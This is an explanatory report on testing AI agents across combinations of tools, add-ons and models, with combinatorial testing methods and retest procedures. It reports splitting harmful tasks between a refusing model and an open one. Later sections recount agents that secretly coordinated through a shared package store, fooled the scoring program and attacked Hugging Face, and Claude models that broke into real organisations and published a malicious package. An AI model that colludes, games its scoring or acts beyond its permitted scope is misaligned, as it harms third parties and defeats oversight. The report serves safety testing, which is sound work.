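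The unit helps show how cheaply an add-on can substitute for an expensive new model. However, each estimate applies to one task, and calculating it requires scores from comparable models trained with different, known amounts of computing power. Leading developers rarely publish those amounts. For some tools, the gain has no finite value. For example, no amount of training will let a model send an email without a connection to a mail system.

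### When adding tools makes a model worse

The comparisons so far each added a few tools chosen to suit the task. Users often connect tools without choosing them for the task, and the results can be worse than with fewer tools. Microsoft uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools or agents that are reasonable individually make the whole system less effective when they are present together. The system may take more steps, cost more, recover badly from errors or fail the task.

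Microsoft's example is Magentic-One, its own team of agents, which can already browse the web and use a command line. If someone adds an MCP server for GitHub, the agents have three ways to do each GitHub task and must choose among them every time. The three also don't share state, so if one agent switches to a different version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old version, and another agent may edit the wrong files.

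To see how common the conditions for interference are, Microsoft built a program that started each server in its survey and listed the tools. A language model, GPT-4.1, then planned test calls for every tool. Many popular servers require a login, so the program could often read their descriptions but not test them fully. The survey found several likely sources of trouble:

- **Name clashes.** The survey found name collisions between 775 tools. The most common name was "search", which 32 different servers used. If an assistant has two tools with the same name, a request for that name is ambiguous. Some harnesses report an error, while others, such as Claude Code, add a prefix to each name. Prefixes don't help much with near-synonyms such as "web_search" and "search_web".
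- **Long outputs.** Sixteen tools returned more than 128,000 tokens, enough to overflow the context of GPT-4o in one call.
- **Large tool sets.** Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the ten largest after the record holder each had more than 100. OpenAI advised developers to offer a model fewer than 20 at once, and five small servers are enough to reach that number.
- **Hidden errors.** Of 5,983 results that servers had not marked as errors, GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 were in fact error messages. One search tool's entire explanation was "error: job".

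Microsoft counted these conditions but did not measure how much they harm performance. The studies it cites found that, in the worst cases, performance fell by 85% with large tool sets and by 91% with overlong tool responses.

Some of the performance lost to badly designed tools is easy to recover. The company Composio found that simplifying the structure of tools' inputs improved tool calling by 47%. Anthropic used an agent to rewrite the descriptions of faulty tools and reported that tasks then took 40% less time. So a model that fails with a badly described tool may succeed after someone edits a few sentences of the description.

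### Can tests with today's strongest tools cover future ones?

A developer cannot test add-ons that do not exist yet, but it could test the model with the strongest tools available now and treat the result as an upper limit on what the model can do. The reasoning is that if the model cannot complete a dangerous task with the best current tools, the tools customers connect later are unlikely to change that.

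This is better than testing the model alone, and the argument is strongest when the test tools let the model run code. ARC Prize also looked at Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which it could write and run programs. Astra built its own tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then wrote others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. A model that can do this depends less on other people for specialised software, so a test with code execution covers many of the tools they might add later.

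An estimate of the most a model can do is only as good as the tester's search for the strongest configuration. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's testing. Nvidia then built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level, according to The Next Web, and Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for the same model with its own software. These results may not be directly comparable with ARC Prize's, because outside teams can normally run only the public games. Even so, 30% was far below the limit of what Opus 5 could do with different software.

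Which tools are strongest also depends on the task. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness made by hand for ARC-AGI-3, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A tester who had picked that harness for its result on the first game would have learned almost nothing about what the model could do on the second with better support. Connecting every strong tool at once doesn't solve this, because the tools could interfere with each other, which would lower the score and make the model look safer than it is.

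Testers can also misjudge what a tool does. For a test of general knowledge, Anthropic considered a tool that fetches web pages from any address the model writes. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model could use such a tool to run its own code on outside websites, beyond the isolated environment meant to contain it. Anthropic switched to a version that opens only addresses already in the conversation. Testers ranking tools by strength would probably have listed the original as a page reader, well below anything that runs code.

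The most serious problem is that a weak add-on can still be dangerous if it gives the model access to something none of the test tools could reach, such as a customer database, a bank account or laboratory equipment. The office assistant's mail sender is a very simple tool that would not help a model read charts or solve mathematics problems, so a developer who chose test tools by how much they raise scores would leave it out. Yet with the file reader and the stored-page web reader already connected, adding the mail sender makes the leak possible.

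## What happens when a second AI model is added?

A second model can give an assistant a new way to act, as a mail sender does, but it can also carry out requests that the first model refuses. Developers train their most capable models to refuse harmful requests. Many less capable models are open, meaning that anyone can download them and modify them, including by removing any refusal training. Someone with access to both kinds can divide a harmful job so that the capable model receives only requests that are harmless in themselves.

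Models can also fail together when nobody intends any harm, because one passes a mistake or an instruction to another.

### A capable model paired with a weaker one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports the first systematic test of pairing a capable model with a weaker one. The models tested are now old, but the design is still useful. The test used 100 programming questions with three security flaws for each, making 300 cases. The goal in each case was a working program that contained the flaw. The capable models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, which nearly always refused, and the weaker ones were five open models.

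To check that the pair was needed, the team also ran each model alone in two baselines. In the first, the model received the whole request in one step. In the second, the team split the task as it did for the pair, but the same model did every part. Without the second baseline, a good result for the pair could have been due to splitting the task rather than to adding a second model.

| Weaker model | Alone, one step | Alone, task split | With Claude 3 Opus | Pair's lead over the better baseline |
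|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |

Claude 3 Opus alone scored 0% on both baselines. Together with Llama 2 70B it succeeded in 128 of the 300 cases, while Llama alone succeeded in at most 10. Splitting the task barely helped Llama 2 70B and made Mistral and Mixtral worse, so it does not explain the improvement.

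The word "safe" in the paper's title describes the Llama models better than the other two. Mistral 7B produced the flawed program in almost a quarter of cases on its own, so much of its 49.7% rate with Opus cannot be attributed to combining the models. Reports of a pair's success rate should also include each model's rate alone.

The lead was largest for models of moderate ability. The two smallest Llama models could make little use of Opus's work, and Mixtral gained only six points, which could be due to chance. The choice of Claude model mattered less. Llama 2 70B still reached 39.0% with Claude 3 Haiku, the least capable of the three Claude models.

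### How reliable is a GPT-4 judge?

Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether each program worked and contained the flaw. The experiment produced about 12,000 outputs, too many to pay security experts to check, and the researchers admit that some of them struggled to judge the programs without a model's help.

Random errors by the judge, GPT-4, could hardly turn 3% into 43%, but a consistent bias is more worrying. Opus writes polished code, and if GPT-4 tended to mark polished code as correct when it wasn't, it would overrate the pairs, because only they built on Opus's work. Jones and colleagues did not have experts check a sample, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

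Later work suggests how much a model judge can miss. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) planted serious mistakes in answers to chemistry tasks and then graded the answers. An earlier method, which counts technical keywords, penalised 10.5% of the mistakes. A language model judge designed for the purpose, which compared each answer with reference answers, penalised 50.9%.

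In another experiment, Jones and colleagues paired two image generators to produce explicit pictures and labelled the results themselves instead of relying on GPT-4. They viewed the pictures in shuffled order, without knowing which system had made each one. For scenes in unrealistic settings, the pair succeeded in 30% of cases, while neither generator alone exceeded 2%. The 43% figure still depends on GPT-4's judgments, but this experiment shows the advantage of a pair without them.

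### Do stronger open models make the pair unnecessary?

Open models have improved a great deal since Llama 2 was released in 2023. If an open model can now do alone what once required two models, a capable model that refuses harmful requests adds little to the danger, and its developer would learn little from testing the two together. Mixtral's small gain from pairing on the programming cases is consistent with this objection.

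But a better open model also works better with a second model. Jones and colleagues ran another test with 130 hacking tasks, which were harder for the models. Mixtral had gained only six points from Opus on the programming cases, but on the hacking tasks its success rate roughly doubled, from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Opus. Mistral 7B, the weaker of the two open models, went from 2.3% to 5.4%.

Kaunismaa and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They trained an open model on a capable model's harmless answers, which closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted capable one on dangerous chemistry tasks. The gain was larger when the answers came from a stronger model. Their main models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. After the training, the open model needs no partner. This complicates comparisons with a model working alone,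 because an open model's solo score may already include help from a model that would have refused the task.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, gives them all to one agent, and clears the agent's history between parts. Its scoring is more objective than Jones and colleagues', since 74.9% of the checks use fixed rules alone and only 11.8% rely solely on a model's judgment. However, its setup corresponds to Jones and colleagues' second baseline, in which one model does every part.

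None of this gives a success rate for a pair of current models. The objection is probably right about tasks that open models already do well. It is much weaker for tasks that are slightly too hard for them, and the set of such tasks changes with every release.

### What a single developer can test

The developer of a capable model does not control the weaker one, but it can download open models and repeat the comparison before release. The pair's lead over the better baseline is an estimate of what the new model would add to the open models that people already have. Other companies' closed models are harder to include because an outside tester usually can't remove their safeguards. Developers also can't test with models that do not exist yet, so Jones and colleagues advise them to keep testing for as long as a model is in use.

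A developer can also examine the requests it receives. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures both how much split requests help a user and how easily the developer could notice them. Its detector keeps the most worrying of many separate requests in memory, but split requests were still harder to flag than standard jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Detection is even harder when a user spreads the parts over several accounts, which *Hidden in Plain Sight* simulates by clearing the agent's history.

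The developer could make its model refuse more requests, but these requests are harmless and mostly come from people with ordinary purposes. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model whose only strength is explaining things, such as a server's logs. It could help a weaker model with an attack, but it would also help the people defending the server.

### Mistakes that spread from one model to another

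Suppose the office assistant sends a contract to a second model for a summary, and the summary gives the wrong payment date. Nothing flags the error to the assistant, so it mails the wrong date to a colleague. Nobody attacked the system, and the mail sender worked correctly.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) studies how such an error travels through larger groups. The researchers planted one false statement in the instructions of the first agent and counted the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. In systems where agents work in a chain, the error advanced one agent at a time. In denser networks an agent may receive it from several others, which makes adoption more likely. In a simplified version of the paper's model, each of *k* agents independently passes the error on with probability *p*, and the chance that the receiver adopts it is

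1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each sender has a 20% chance of passing an error to the receiver, three senders with the same error have a 48.8% chance of passing it on. The receiver may take the three messages as independent confirmation when they all come from the same mistake. The full mathematical model also has a threshold, like an epidemic's, above which a single error can spread quickly through the group.

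Whether groups make more mistakes in practice depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. On average, teams did about as well as single agents, with a change of −0.3%, but the average hides very large differences:

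- **Financial analysis.** Teams under a lead agent raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The agents could research regulation, company filings and operations in parallel.
- **Planning in the game Minecraft.** Agents working independently lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%. Each step depended on the one before, so dividing the work mostly created extra messages and duplicated effort.

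Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and teams under a lead agent 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures created, based on records of the runs. They don't count wrong results. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Independent teams, for example, failed 63.0% of the time on average, compared with 53.4% for single agents, a ratio of 1.18.

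The agents in the independent teams also never exchanged messages, so the 17.2 figure cannot measure mistakes passed between them. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification had no statistically significant relationship with success. Their results support testing a team on the task it will do, but they are weak evidence that errors routinely multiply. Kim and colleagues also measured only whether agents finished their work, not whether they did any harm.

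### Instructions that no person gave

Agents also send each other instructions. The Irish Examiner's *‘Exploit every vulnerability’* describes a test in which a lead agent and two sub-agents had to collect information from a company's internal system. The lead agent was told to be a strong manager and to have the sub-agents work creatively around obstacles. Nobody told any of the agents to bypass security.

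When a sub-agent reported that only administrators could open a document, the lead agent replied that the board was furious and demanded a breakthrough. The sub-agent received this message as part of its task and had no reliable way to tell what the user had asked for from what the lead agent had added. The testers are partly responsible, since their instruction to "work around any obstacles" makes bad behavior more likely, but a manager might well write that in an ordinary prompt.

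Anthropic built an AI consultancy and an AI software team, in which agents had different roles and shared a goal. It found that the teams' solutions were more effective than a single agent's but less ethical. A developer that tested only the single agent would therefore have overestimated how ethically a team of such agents would behave.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The largest known case of agents working together without permission happened during a test in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents fully isolated from one another. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher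 from Redwood Research.

Each agent had its own closed environment, but all installed software from the same internal package store. As METR understands it, the store's design did not keep its users apart. Mistakes in the test made an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks impossible. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in the store and started leaving messages there.

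About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of their work went into fooling the program that scored the test. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and some acted as coordinators. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found nine in which the agent had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

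About 700 agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concludes that they mainly hoped to learn how the scoring worked. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part, although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They were also mistaken, because OpenAI had not switched on the check they were trying to get past.

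The incident shows how easily testers can be wrong about which configuration they are testing. OpenAI had planned a very large number of one-agent configurations, but the package store joined about 1,200 of them into a single system. In Spera's terms, the list of rules lacked one under which a shared store and a second agent together make communication possible. To rely on isolation, a tester has to try to pass messages between agents through everything they share, including services that nobody thinks of as a means of communication.

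Removing one channel may not stop agents from communicating. Agents had exchanged messages through the store in June. On 6 July, while investigating an outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. By 8 July agents were communicating through the new copy, and Scientific American reports that they had re-created the board by another method.

When isolation between agents fails, the measurements also become unreliable. If agents share answers and techniques, their scores no longer measure what each could do alone, and their runs are no longer independent observations.

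It is less clear how much the agents gained from working together. METR believes they reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, but says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination was useful. METR had no access to the main model and could not rerun the same agents without a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites Anthropic results in which groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as single agents that used the same amount of text. The Foundation expects coordination to matter more in real attacks.

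METR's account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyse them, and they caught it making errors. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' motives.

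The agents all came from one developer, OpenAI. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also switched off Sol's filters against hacking for the test, and METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. The incident is strong evidence about cases where isolation is assumed, but we can learn little from it about ordinary products or agents from different companies. However, METR mentions reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes agents acting against real people and organisations in one of the institute's own tests.

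### Models from different developers

No published study seems to examine failures that appear only when models from different developers interact. Jones and colleagues combined such models, but a malicious user controlled every exchange between them. Kim and colleagues used models from three developers, but each of their 260 configurations contained only one model.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that exchanges between agents could eventually outnumber those that involve people. The link blogger skybrian, in *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*, quotes one of its experiments, in which three agents, initially unaware of one another, each had to translate the same program into a different programming language on a shared machine. Their instructions conflict only when they work side by side, so this setup can reveal a failure that would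 not appear if each agent were tested alone. All three ran on the same Claude model, so the experiment does not show how different models interact.

A mixed group could be better or worse than a uniform one. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so a model from another developer might catch mistakes that a copy would miss. But METR noticed that the agents at OpenAI immediately understood very terse messages from each other, perhaps because they were the same or similar models. Agents from different companies might misunderstand each other more often, which would make it harder for them to organise an attack but also make accidents in ordinary work more likely.

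On the financial tasks in Kim and colleagues' study, a lead agent improved the success rate by 69.9% with OpenAI's models, 127.5% with Anthropic's and 164.3% with Google's. If the benefit of the same arrangement varies this much between developers, a test of a team built from one company's models is a poor guide to a team built from another's, and probably to a team that mixes the two.

To test whether a failure comes from combining different developers' models, a tester would run the same task with two agents from the first company, two from the second, and one from each. The failure would be attributed to the combination only if it appeared in the mixed pair and in neither of the others. Two companies' models are enough for a first experiment, but real networks may contain many more agents.

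*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes larger groups manageable by having each model write its strategy as a program. A tester can read the programs before running them, then simulate hundreds of agents in situations where individual and common interests conflict. However, the agents can only do what their programs provide for, so a simulation of this kind would be unlikely to produce anything like the message board that the agents at OpenAI invented during the test.

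## How can a developer test combinations when there are too many to try?

Suppose a company lets its staff turn each of an assistant's 20 add-ons on or off. That makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets. Testing each set for one minute would take about two years, and a 21st add-on would double the time. But 20 add-ons form only 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Software testers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. Their methods help here, although some of the evidence for those methods may not carry over.

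### Covering every pair with eight configurations

Combinatorial interaction testing means choosing a few configurations that together contain all the small combinations, such as pairs. This saves work because each configuration covers many pairs. For example, a configuration with 11 add-ons switched on contains 55 pairs.

Testers choose the configurations with a covering array, a list of tests in which every setting of every pair occurs at least once. Two on/off add-ons have four settings: both off, both on, and each on without the other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an array that covers all pairs of four on/off factors in five tests instead of 16. Applied to the office assistant, with a calendar connector as the fourth add-on, it looks like this:

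| Configuration | File reader | Web reader | Mail sender | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off | On |
| 5 | On | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. For instance, the file reader and the mail sender are both off in configuration 1 and both on in configurations 3 and 5, while of the two, only the mail sender is on in configuration 2 and only the file reader in configuration 4. Configuration 5 happens to contain the three add-ons that make a leak possible with stored pages, but an array built for pairs does not guarantee that every triple appears.

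For 20 add-ons, eight configurations are enough. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, describe how to build them:

1. Switch everything off in one configuration.
2. For each add-on, pick four of the other seven configurations and switch it on in those. Pick a different group of four for every add-on.

Any two groups of four chosen from seven configurations must overlap, so any two add-ons are on together at least once. The groups are the same size but not identical, so each add-on is also on at least once without the other. Both are off in the first configuration. There are 35 ways to choose four configurations from seven, so the same eight configurations can cover up to 35 add-ons. By the same theorem, ten configurations can cover 126.

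Larger combinations need more tests. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide for software testers, covers all triples of ten on/off factors in 13 tests, compared with 1,024 for every possible set. In general, the number of tests is roughly proportional to

*v*^*t* × log *n*,

where *n* is the number of factors, *v* the number of values each can take and *t* the size of the combinations. Adding factors is therefore cheap, and NIST has built test lists for more than 2,000. Testing several versions of each add-on is more expensive, and so is moving from pairs to triples.

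Testing many add-ons together reduces the number of runs but makes failures harder to trace. In the 20-add-on array, the seven configurations with any add-ons switched on have an average of more than 11 each. If one of them fails, the tester has to switch add-ons off to find out which were responsible. Large sets can also make an agent worse at its task, as Microsoft found in its work on tool-space interference. An agent that gives up early may never reach the step where the failure would have occurred, so a run counts as a test of a pair only if the agent had a real chance to use both add-ons.

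### How many factors does a failure usually involve?

Testing pairs makes sense only if most failures involve no more than two factors. NIST began collecting data on this in 1999. In a NASA database application, 67% of the failures could be triggered by a single factor. Testing all pairs would have exposed 93% of the failures, and testing all triples 98%. Detection rates for the other applications in the data rose similarly, reaching 100% at four to six factors. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule: most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more.

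The data come from six sets of failures listed in NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*. They include 15 years of medical device recalls and failures in a web browser, a server and network security software. In one set, from an aircraft collision-avoidance module, researchers had planted the errors. NIST describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive", but recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors where high assurance is needed.

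There is good reason to doubt that the same percentages apply to AI agents. NIST's example of an interaction failure is a program that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. A programmer wrote those two conditions, and programmers rarely write conditions with ten parts. According to NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a neural network's behaviour depends on connections formed from large amounts of data, so there is no similar reason to expect its failures to depend on only a few factors.

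Conventional programs also tend to fail every time the same conditions recur, whereas a model may fail once in 50 attempts. The tester also has to know what the factors are. The wording of the user's request, the order of the tools in the context and the text of a web page could all matter, but none of them appears on a list of add-ons. A failure that seems to involve two add-ons may therefore depend on five conditions. Finally, NIST's data mostly concern accidental failures, but someone who writes a prompt injection can look for a rare combination on purpose.

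NIST calls the testing of autonomous systems with neural networks an unsolved problem. It still recommends combinatorial methods for them, because the usual measures of how thoroughly tests exercise code do not apply to many AI components. It gives the example of a fatal self-driving car crash involving a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. Testing each condition separately would not have revealed the problem. NIST also cites a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues on driving systems, in which testing three factors at a time found every type of fault, while random and search-based testing did not always.

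For add-ons, a covering array is a good way to test every pair, but a developer who has done so cannot claim to have found 93% of the failures. Some of the failures that Zhang and colleagues found needed three updates at once, so testing pairs alone is not enough.

### What is possible and what is likely

A static check, which examines the add-ons' capabilities without running the model, can sometimes replace all these tests. In Spera's model, every subset of a safe set is also safe. If the closure of all 20 add-ons together contains nothing forbidden, that one calculation clears all 1,048,576 sets, including every pair and triple.

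Wang and colleagues built a checker for installed skills that takes less than a millisecond per installation, although it looks only for their ten forbidden patterns. The full set of 20 add-ons is likely to fail, since any 20 useful add-ons will probably include all three parts of the lethal trifecta. If it does fail, checking every set separately would be worthwhile because it would produce a complete list of the minimal unsafe sets. At a millisecond per set, checking all 1,048,576 sets would take about 17 minutes. With 40 add-ons, the separate checks would take about 35 years, but checking the full set once would still be quick.

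The shortcut doesn't work for measuring how often a model does something, because adding a tool can make a failure less likely, as in Wang and colleagues' control experiment. An office assistant might leak a document through its only email tool, but stop doing so once it also has a messaging tool that it uses instead and that asks for confirmation. Passing a test with all 20 add-ons therefore doesn't show that the assistant would pass with a smaller set, or vice versa. This is also why a covering array includes settings in which an add-on is off.

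The two approaches work best together. If the static check finds that a set cannot leak data, and the check's rules are correct, the tester doesn't need to run the model hundreds of times to look for leaks. The tester can use those runs on sets that can leak data. Ordinary mistakes, such as sending a contract to the wrong colleague, need their own tests.

### How many runs does each configuration need?

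A configuration that behaves well once may still fail the next time. If the chance of failure in each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

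Repetition makes even the small combinations expensive:

| What the tester covers, for 20 add-ons | Configurations | Runs at 300 each |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, with a covering array | 8 | 2,400 |
| Every pair separately | 190 | 57,000 |
| Every pair, each add-on alone, and none | 211 | 63,300 |
| Every triple separately | 1,140 | 342,000 |
| Every possible set | 1,048,576 | 314,572,800 |

The top row needs only 2,400 runs, compared with 57,000 in the row below, but it supports a weaker claim because those runs bound the failure rates of just eight particular configurations. A pair that rarely fails among nine other add-ons may fail more often when the others are absent. The array is best for finding combinations to test further.

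Even 57,000 clean runs give 95% confidence only for each pair separately. If all 190 pairs failed 1% of the time, about nine would still get through 300 runs without a failure. For 95% confidence in all the pairs at once, the tester would need 821 clean runs per pair, or about 156,000 altogether. A 1% limit is also not very strict, since an assistant that handles 10,000 requests a day could fail 100 times a day and stay within it.

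The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. Repeating one request three hundred times gives a good estimate for that request but little information about others. Runs that share a memory or a file store can influence one another, as the agents at OpenAI did through their package store.

### A procedure for testing add-ons

A developer with limited time can bring these methods together in five steps.

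**1. A developer can sort the add-ons by what they can read, change and send.** The sorting should separate access to private data from access to text written by strangers, because a leak through prompt injection requires both. Sorting by an add-on's code and permissions is safer than sorting by its description, as Anthropic found with its page-fetching tool.

**2. The tester can choose a representative of each class.** Drug developers similarly study a new drug alongside a few representative ones instead of every medicine a patient might take. Suppose the 20 add-ons fall into six classes. Six representatives form 64 possible sets, and testing each set 300 times takes 19,200 runs. That is about a third of the runs needed to test all 190 pairs, and it includes every triple and larger combination of the representatives.

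The weakness is that add-ons in the same class may behave differently; for example, only one of two mail senders may ask for confirmation. It makes sense to choose the add-ons with the widest access, and to test two from any class where a failure would be especially harmful. Two add-ons from the same class can also interfere with each other, for example if both offer a tool called "search", so the tester should also try a few such pairs.

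**3. The tester can run the task with neither add-on, each alone, and both.** The Hong Kong experiments used this four-way comparison. The task should give the agent a reason to use both add-ons. If one add-on fails in 2% of runs and the other in 3%, and they don't affect each other, about 5% of runs should fail when both are present. A failure rate of 20% would be strong evidence that they interact.

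Somebody also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. NIST calls this the oracle problem and notes that 1,000 tests are of little use if nobody knows what the right results are. To detect leaks, the tester can put a unique phrase in a private document and search for it in everything that leaves the system. This catches copied text reliably but would miss a paraphrase.

**4. Some tool output should be hostile.** Some of the test web pages, emails, tool descriptions and results should contain instructions from an imaginary attacker. The tester should also run the same tasks with clean content, to separate the effects of prompt injection from ordinary mistakes. A fixed set of attacks gives only a rough idea of the danger, since a real attacker can try something else when the first attempt fails.

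**5. Retest when a part changes.** The tester should keep an exact record of each configuration, including the tool descriptions, so later changes are easy to notice. How much to retest depends on what changed.

### What to retest after a change

If one of the 20 add-ons changes, 19 of the 190 pairs include it. A new model or harness affects every pair.

| Change | Pairs to retest | Runs at 300 each |
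|---|---|---|
| One of the 20 add-ons changes | 19 | 5,700 |
| Someone adds a 21st add-on | 20 | 6,000 |
| The model or harness changes | 190 | 57,000 |

The covering array also needs fewer runs when a developer changes an add-on or introduces a new one. Each add-on is on in four of the eight configurations, so when it changes, the developer needs to rerun only those four. A 21st add-on fits into the existing array and affects only four configurations. Either change takes 1,200 runs.

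Zhang and colleagues give a formula for larger combinations. They divide a harness into types of component: memory, prompts and skills, and tools. A state is one version of a component. When a new state appears in one type, it can combine with any state from each of the other types, or with none. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of states in the other two types, the number of new combinations is

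(1 + *n*₁)(1 + *n*₂) − 1,

where the final −1 removes the case in which the new state is alone. With ten states in each type, that gives 11 × 11 − 1 = 120 new combinations from a single change, or 36,000 runs at 300 each. The formula allows only one state of each type at a time. Add-ons can all be on at once, so the number of possible sets grows much faster.

Repeating every test after a change would still not catch every failure. Zhang and colleagues compared two published methods for checking updates. SHE re-evaluates the whole harness, while HarnessLens checks only changes that seem likely to affect behaviour. On the AgentDojo tasks, SHE needed 1,200 extra runs per update and missed 6 of the 22 known compositional failures, while HarnessLens needed 114 and missed 8. On Agent Security Bench, each missed 5 of 19, and HarnessLens used fewer than half as many runs as SHE.

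Zhang and colleagues justify whole-harness checks on the grounds that two components can be present during a test without affecting the same action, so a failure stays hidden until a later task uses both. If this is the main reason, a developer may gain more from choosing tasks that make the changed add-on work with others than from repeating the old tasks many more times. However, the comparison comes from the same single model and narrow set of tasks as the failure counts.

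### Benchmarks and official guidance

A developer can start with several benchmarks for agent security, which are published sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. Wang and colleagues describe AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent as tests of how well agents withstand prompt injection through individual tools. They also mention TOP-R, a study of privacy leaks that involve several tools. Agent-SafetyBench covers unsafe behaviour more broadly.

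The most useful part of such a benchmark may be its environment. Zhang and colleagues chose AgentDojo, Agent-SafetyBench and Agent Security Bench because the agent can call the tools and explicit rules define what counts as a violation, but the researchers had to build the combinations themselves. A good score on one of these benchmarks applies only to the model with that benchmark's tools. The developer still has to add its customers' tools and compare how the model behaves with each tool alone and with them together. AgentDojo and Agent-SafetyBench also date from 2024 and Agent Security Bench from 2025, before public marketplaces for skills became popular.

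NIST's published guidance has a similar gap. It doesn't tell a developer how many add-ons to test, which attacks to include or what failure rate is acceptable. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* explains how to cover combinations of operating systems, browsers and databases, and the method transfers easily to a list of add-ons. NIST's advice on AI, which it updated in June 2026, is mainly about vehicles. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, say only that combinatorial testing "can add confidence" in autonomous systems.

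### Simulated or live tools?

Most of these runs have to use simulated tools, because tens of thousands of runs against a real mail service would be slow and expensive, and some might send real emails. A simulated mail service records messages without delivering them, so a failed test harms nobody. The tester can also reset it after every run, give it the same inbox each time and plant hostile messages in it.

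But a simulation contains only what its author thought of. A live server may return a very long result or an unexpected error, or change its tool descriptions overnight. A test that replaces the live web reader with stored pages will miss the leak.

A good compromise is to run the add-on's real code in a closed network with invented data. This isn't possible for a server that runs on someone else's machine, but the tester can record its responses and replay them. The tester can then do a smaller number of live runs, with test accounts and no real customers' data, to check whether the simulation behaves like the real service.

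Models may also behave differently if they believe a test is only a simulation. Anthropic learned how much this can matter when some of its tests turned out to be connected to the internet.

### Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of these runs involved break-ins at three real organisations. The tests ran in environments from an outside partner, Irregular, and Claude's task was to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but the environments did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

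The three models involved behaved differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, and it gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in the public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
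- **An internal research model** could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

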